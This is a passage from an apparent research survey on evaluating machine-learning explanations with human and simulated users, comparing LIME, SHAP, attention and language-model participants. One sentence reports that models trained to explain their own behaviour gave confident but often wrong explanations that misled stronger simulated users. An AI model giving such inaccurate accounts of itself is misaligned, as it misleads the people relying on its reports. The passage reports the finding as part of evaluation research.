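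The simplest way to include time is to subtract its value from the utility. If $t$ is the number of minutes spent and $\lambda$ the value of a minute, the net utility is $u-\lambda t$. Lai and Tan's participants took 8.3 minutes on average when they saw the prediction with its stated accuracy, and 14.4 minutes when they saw similar examples without a prediction. The examples raised accuracy by 3.3 points over no help, or about two-thirds of a correct answer per 20 reviews. If people without help took the overall average of 11 minutes, each additional correct answer took about five more minutes of reading.

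Time also affects the comparison between uses. People spend time on explanations for every case in decision support but only once in training, so the training time per decision falls as they judge more cases. The tutorial with random examples in Lai, Liu and Tan's first experiment took an extra 7.9 minutes and raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. If a correct judgement is worth one minute, the gain in accuracy makes up for the tutorial's extra time after about 125 reviews, provided that people remember what they learned. In debugging, one developer's time may improve thousands of later predictions. Researchers should therefore state how many decisions they assume will follow.

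### Purposes without a clear utility

Some purposes seem to have no score. Someone refused a loan may want an explanation in order to contest the decision, and it is not obvious what number would measure success. Hullman and colleagues formalise a related case, in which the applicant looks for changes that would lead the model to approve the loan. Utility is highest when the prediction for the changed application matches the desired one. This does not measure how well an explanation helps an applicant challenge a refusal they think was wrong.

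Contesting can also be written as a task. The state is whether there are valid grounds for an appeal, and the actions are to appeal or to accept the refusal. If the applicant gains $W$ from a successful appeal and loses $K$ from a failed one, they should appeal when the probability of success is above $K/(K+W)$. That threshold is 10% when $W$ is nine times as large as $K$, and 50% when the two are equal. Applicants will disagree about these amounts, and a lender would set them differently, so a researcher has to say whose utility the experiment measures.

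Researchers can often compare methods without settling the amounts. With two possible states, any choice between two actions depends on a threshold of this kind. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that if one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable for every utility function. An experimenter could ask people how likely they think an appeal is to succeed, then score the same answers at many thresholds. If people do better with one method at every threshold, the disagreement about costs doesn't matter. If the order changes at some threshold, the best method depends on what the applicant has at stake.

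Hullman and colleagues also suggest reporting the worst case over all thresholds, but this is too strict for most purposes. For example, a website might remove any review with more than a 10% chance of being fake. If its model is right 87% of the time, even a review labelled genuine has a 13% chance of being fake, so the site would remove every review whatever the model predicted. The prediction has no value at that threshold, so its worst-case value is zero. Reporting results over a range of realistic thresholds would be more useful.

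A harder version of the objection is that people have a right to the reasons for a decision even if knowing them changes nothing. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues argue that such an explanation must be based on the model's actual decision function, and that a developer cannot simply invent a plausible explanation. Researchers can treat this as a pass-or-fail condition, first excluding methods that give false reasons and then comparing the rest by their usefulness for a task. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local methods would meet the condition unless the developer also disclosed how simple the model is, or the range of similar cases for which the explanation remains valid.

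## Can simulated users replace people in these comparisons?

Simulated users can cheaply screen out explanations that contain no usable information for a task, but they cannot yet replace people when comparing the rest. In two experiments, methods that gave a trained program a very large advantage also helped people. Smaller differences between methods have not reliably appeared with people. In a test that resembles human training, programs learned more from attention scores than from LIME, whereas Lai, Liu and Tan's participants did better with LIME.

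### How SimEvals works

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals to help researchers choose explanation methods before they pay for an experiment with people. It works as follows:

1. Choose a dataset, a type of model to explain, and a rule that gives the correct answer to each question.
2. Build the questions. Each contains what a participant would see, such as the case, the model's prediction and LIME's scores, written as a list of numbers.
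3. For each kind of explanation, train a separate program on questions with their correct answers. This corresponds to a participant's practice.
4. Test each program on new questions, and compare its accuracy with that of a program that had no explanations.

The program learns how to use an explanation, whereas in some earlier simulations the researchers wrote the rule for using it. For example, one study simulated a LIME user by applying LIME's linear model directly to new cases.

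Chen and colleagues tried three uses, none of them with text:

- **Forward simulation:** predict whether a model will say that a person in US census data earns more than $50,000.
- **Counterfactual reasoning:** say whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased.
- **Data faults:** say whether a model learned from corrupted data. To create the fault, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values.

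They compared the forward simulation results with an earlier human experiment and ran their own experiments for the other two uses. Each experiment had 80 Mechanical Turk workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. For counterfactual reasoning, workers saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and judged whether making it longer would raise the price. For data faults, they saw plots that summarised the explanations of 1,000 cases.

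One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves themselves serve as the explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Explanation | Counterfactual: programs | Counterfactual: people | Data fault: programs | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |
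| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |

Simulated users and people agreed on the largest differences between methods. LIME was the only method that helped people with counterfactual reasoning, while SHAP and GAM were significantly better than LIME for finding the data fault. Simulated users also did better with LIME than with SHAP on the first task and worse on the second. The two experiments also used different data and displays, so the task may not be the only cause of this reversal.

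The difference between LIME and SHAP matters for counterfactual reasoning. A LIME coefficient estimates how the output would change if a feature changed slightly, while a SHAP value is the part of the output attributed to the feature's current value. A table's length can therefore have a positive SHAP value even if making the table longer would lower its predicted price.

Smaller gaps between the programs did not carry over to people. In counterfactual reasoning, the programs did best with LIME, followed by SHAP, GAM and the prediction alone, but the order of the last three was reversed for people. With LIME, the program detected the data fault 75.9% of the time, while people did no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues caution that small differences between programs may not apply to people, and that a program's accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy.

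### Forward simulation by students

The human results for forward simulation come from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They tested 32 undergraduates on film-review excerpts and the census data with five explanation methods, including LIME and Anchor's short rules. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new cases again. They could not see explanations while predicting.

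In a second test, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, then did so again with an explanation of the original prediction. In both tests, the model was wrong on half the original cases, so students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

With both tests combined, LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014). On film reviews it raised accuracy by 1.0 point, and no method had a significant effect. The confidence intervals extend about ten points either way, so a moderate benefit for text remains possible. In the forward test alone, LIME's 5.7-point gain across both kinds of data was not significant. No group repeated the tests without explanations, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

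In one film-review example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered sentence replaced that word and two others, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and students could not use it to predict what the model would do. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

On the census data, Chen and colleagues' programs and these students both scored highest with LIME, second highest with Anchor and lowest with no explanation. After 16 training examples, the programs scored 94.2%, 89.2% and 82.3%, respectively. Students scored about 82%, 76% and 71%.

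This agreement is weaker than it looks. The programs had an explanation of every test case, while students in the forward test had none. The students' figures also combine the two tests. Most importantly, the LIME explanation included the prediction of LIME's own linear model, which nearly gives away the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the program only LIME's feature weights, it scored 86.3% after 16 examples, slightly below its score with Anchor. The program scored higher with LIME again only when it had 1,000 examples.

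The programs also did well with SHAP, whose scores add up to the model's output. Participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study did well with signed SHAP scores, but only while they could see the scores.

### Rerunning the fraud experiment

None of these three uses is decision support. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied that use in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, repeating Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud experiment with programs in place of the three analysts. For each condition, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 1,000 transactions and tested it on the 500 transactions that the analysts had reviewed in that condition. The table shows the share of revenue lost.

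| Information shown | Programs | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction + model score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| The same + LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| The same + SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| The same + TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |

No explanation made a significant difference to either group, and Martin and colleagues count this as initial evidence for running simulations first. But two experiments can easily both find no difference if they are too small to detect one. The 90% confidence interval for the program with the score alone runs from 4.7% to 12.7%. On average, the programs lost less revenue with SHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, while the analysts lost more.

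The programs were also poor at predicting individual decisions. Martin and colleagues measured how well each program's output separated the transactions analysts called fraudulent from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programs scored 0.68 to 0.73, about the same as the original fraud score (0.70 to 0.73).

A simulation can still suggest designs worth testing on people. When Martin and colleagues withheld the transaction and gave the simulated users only the score and the explanation, losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore work faster from a score and six well-chosen features than from all 112. But in interviews, the analysts said that all the features could matter about equally in a legitimate transaction, so the shorter display might not suit them.

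### A student that learns without explanations at the test

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, devised a simulation closer to human training. A "student" model learns to predict the outputs of a "teacher" model. Some students also receive explanations of the teacher's outputs during training, but none has them at the test. If $f_T$ is the teacher and $f_S$ a student, the student's accuracy is the share of new texts on which they agree:

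$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\bigr]$$

The value of the explanations is the student's gain from them,

$$A(f_{S,E},f_T)-A(f_{S,D},f_T)$$

where $f_{S,E}$ is the student that trained with explanations and $f_{S,D}$ the student that trained on the teacher's outputs alone.

Removing the explanations before the test prevents students from reading the answers off them. For example, an explanation could mark the first words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. These marks would be unrelated to the teacher's reasons, but they would reveal the answer to anyone who saw them at the test. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, students that trained with such marks scored 82.8%, compared with 91.5% for students that had no explanations.

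The teacher was a BERT model that judged film reviews. Each method marked the 10% of words it scored highest, without signs. Students learned from the marks in one of two ways. Some trained to direct their own attention towards the marked words, and others took on the extra task of predicting which words had marks. These are some of the students' accuracies:

| Words marked by | BERT student, attention directed, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, extra task, 4,000 reviews | LSTM student, extra task, 4,000 reviews |
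|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 91.5% | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| Random choice | 90.6% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.0% | 77.1% |
| Gradient, norm | 91.6% | 94.3% | 77.3% |
| Gradient times input | 91.7% | 94.4% | 77.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% |

Attention helped the BERT students most, usually followed by integrated gradients, while LIME and plain gradients helped little. Attention also led when students learned through the extra task, so its success was not just a result of training them to direct their attention. For the LSTM student, random marks produced a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 7.0 for attention, so most of that benefit did not depend on which words the method chose.

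The rankings were fairly stable across different students and ways of learning, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. LIME did much better on two standard faithfulness tests, coming first on both. Pruthi and colleagues say this is because the tests and LIME both use texts with deleted words.

### Why did programs prefer attention when people did better with LIME?

Lai, Liu and Tan's participants could see the highlights during the test, and only LIME's highlights had two colours. Pruthi and colleagues gave every method the same unsigned marks and removed them before the test. Their experiment is a fairer comparison of what the two methods teach, and its results are consistent with the suspicion that LIME's lead came from its colours.

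However, the students were programs, and they learned from at least a thousand reviews instead of ten. They also had to predict the teacher's output, including its mistakes, instead of the correct answer.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried their test on 30 crowd workers. Each worker studied 40 film reviews with highlights, then predicted the teacher's output for 20 reviews without highlights. Workers scored 68% after studying LIME highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 75% after random ones, and none of these differences was significant. With ten people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more. Detecting a 2.6-point lead for attention over LIME, the gap among the BERT students in the first column, would take roughly 240 people per group.

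### Explanations designed to teach a program

If a student's accuracy measures the quality of an explanation, a researcher can also use it to improve the explanation. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did this with attention scores. They gave each attention head a weight and adjusted the weights $\phi$ to make the student as good as possible at predicting the teacher:

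$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_x\,L\bigl(f_{S(\phi)}(x),\,f_T(x)\bigr)$$

where $S(\phi)$ is the student after training with the explanations that $\phi$ produces, and $L$ is the size of its error. Training a new student for every possible $\phi$ would take too long, so the procedure alternates between the two. The student takes one step towards matching the teacher, and the weights then take one step towards making the student more accurate on other texts. Most heads end up with a weight of zero.

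On film reviews, the learned weights made a large difference to students with little training data.

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 83.0% | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Attention, last layer | 80.9% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Attention, average of all layers | 83.0% | 85.7% | 90.1% |
| Attention, learned weights | 91.5% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

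Students learned nothing useful from last-layer attention, the kind that Lai, Liu and Tan displayed, when they had 500 or 1,000 reviews, but they learned a great deal from it with 2,000. How useful attention appears therefore depends on which heads supply the scores and how many examples the student has. Fernandes and colleagues did not test LIME. Learned weights had a smaller advantage on images, and the L2 norm of the gradient sometimes did slightly better on judging translations.

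The learned explanations also matched the words that annotators had marked in film reviews more closely than the other methods' explanations did, and three volunteers ranked them first for images. But Fernandes and colleagues did not measure whether these explanations helped people predict the teacher model's outputs, so it is unknown whether explanations designed to teach a program also teach people.

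### Language models as participants

The programs in these experiments start with no knowledge of the task and receive numbers or marks instead of instructions, but a language model can read the same instructions as a person. *ConSim* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models to predict classifiers' outputs from explanations based on concepts instead of words. The paper presents these simulations as an approximation that can justify a later human study, and cites a 2024 finding by De Bona and colleagues that such simulations tend to reach conclusions similar to human studies.

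A language model simulating a user may already know the task well enough not to need the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) extended the *ConSim* experiments to feature attributions and written reasons, and found that the simulated users seemed to rely heavily on this prior knowledge. Replacing the class names with neutral labels makes that harder, but an uninformative explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for.

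Results can also depend on which language model simulates the user. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulated users, which predicted how changing the prompt would affect the behaviour. The explanations helped the weaker simulated users and misled the stronger ones, because they were specific and confident but often wrong. Testing only one simulated user could have led to either conclusion.

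*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used a language model to predict how another model would answer altered questions. Among attribution-based explanations, whole sentences helped the predictions most, and rewriting the evidence in fluent prose added very little. This is a reasonable result if we only consider the information in an explanation, but fluent prose might still make a person more inclined to believe the explanation.

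It is hard to judge whether simulated users agree with people if the human results are uncertain. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) prompts models to act as participants in studies of explanations, including one about reliance on AI predictions. The paper notes that its human rankings come from average scores and that not all the differences between those scores were significant, so a simulation that matches a ranking may be matching noise. A match can also happen by chance. Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking would match the human one one time in six.

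*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) uses a better standard, agreement between people, because a simulated participant can hardly match people better than they match each other. People and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same explanations, and the study compares how often the model's judgments match a person's with how often two people's judgments match.

Evidence from outside explainable AI is discouraging. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model trained on data from psychology experiments. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate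 the behaviour of 30 people, though they present their study as a case analysis, not a verdict on the method.

More capable models will not necessarily be better substitutes for people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants reproduced classic experiments but could be unrealistically accurate. If simulated participants rarely make mistakes, it is hard to use them to test whether an explanation prevents mistakes.

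*UnexpectedParrots* instead uses language models to test an experiment's questions before people see them. Researchers read the models' reasoning to check that the models interpret a question consistently. This could expose an ambiguous instruction even if the models' answers don't resemble people's.

### What can a simulation rule out?

If a well-trained program does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little that a newcomer to the task could use. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the method should be dropped. In the counterfactual task, Chen and colleagues replaced their neural network with LightGBM, a program built from decision trees. With LIME explanations and 16 training examples, it scored 48%, no better than guessing. With 64 examples, it scored 99.6%. The explanations contained useful information in both cases, but 16 examples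 were too few for the program to find it.

A program can also learn so well that it barely benefits from explanations that might help people. Hullman and colleagues proved that an explanation computed from the text and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, so its measured value should shrink as the program improves. When Pruthi and colleagues tested explanations of a question-answering model, the explanations raised the program's F1 score by 7.9 points after 250 training examples, 2.9 after 4,000 and 0.6 after 16,000. Researchers should therefore try several kinds of program and several amounts of training before they reject a method.

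Even then, tests with simulated users may rule out an explanation that people could use, because people have knowledge that the program lacks. For instance, a program trained only on numbers would need many labelled examples to learn that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

Three kinds of human failure are largely invisible to these simulations:

- **Over-reliance:** A program that trains on correct answers learns how far to follow a prediction. People often follow it too far. In Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment, the most helpful explanations led people to accept 89.2% of right answers, but they still corrected only 47.5% of wrong ones.
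- **Misreading:** In pilot studies for the furniture task, Chen and colleagues told people that a positive score meant a feature contributed to a high price. Many concluded that increasing the feature would raise the price, which does not follow. Chen and colleagues shortened the definition for the main experiment. The programs' results would have been the same with either wording.
- **Effort:** A program uses every number it receives. People in the same pilots struggled when the furniture had three or more features, and Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples.

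A researcher could add these failures to a simulation, for example by making the simulated user follow half of all wrong predictions. But that rate has to come from experiments with people, and it may differ between explanation methods, which is the difference the comparison is meant to measure.

Researchers who use simulations to screen explanation methods should also test a few of the rejected methods on people. Otherwise, they won't know how often they reject a method that would have helped.
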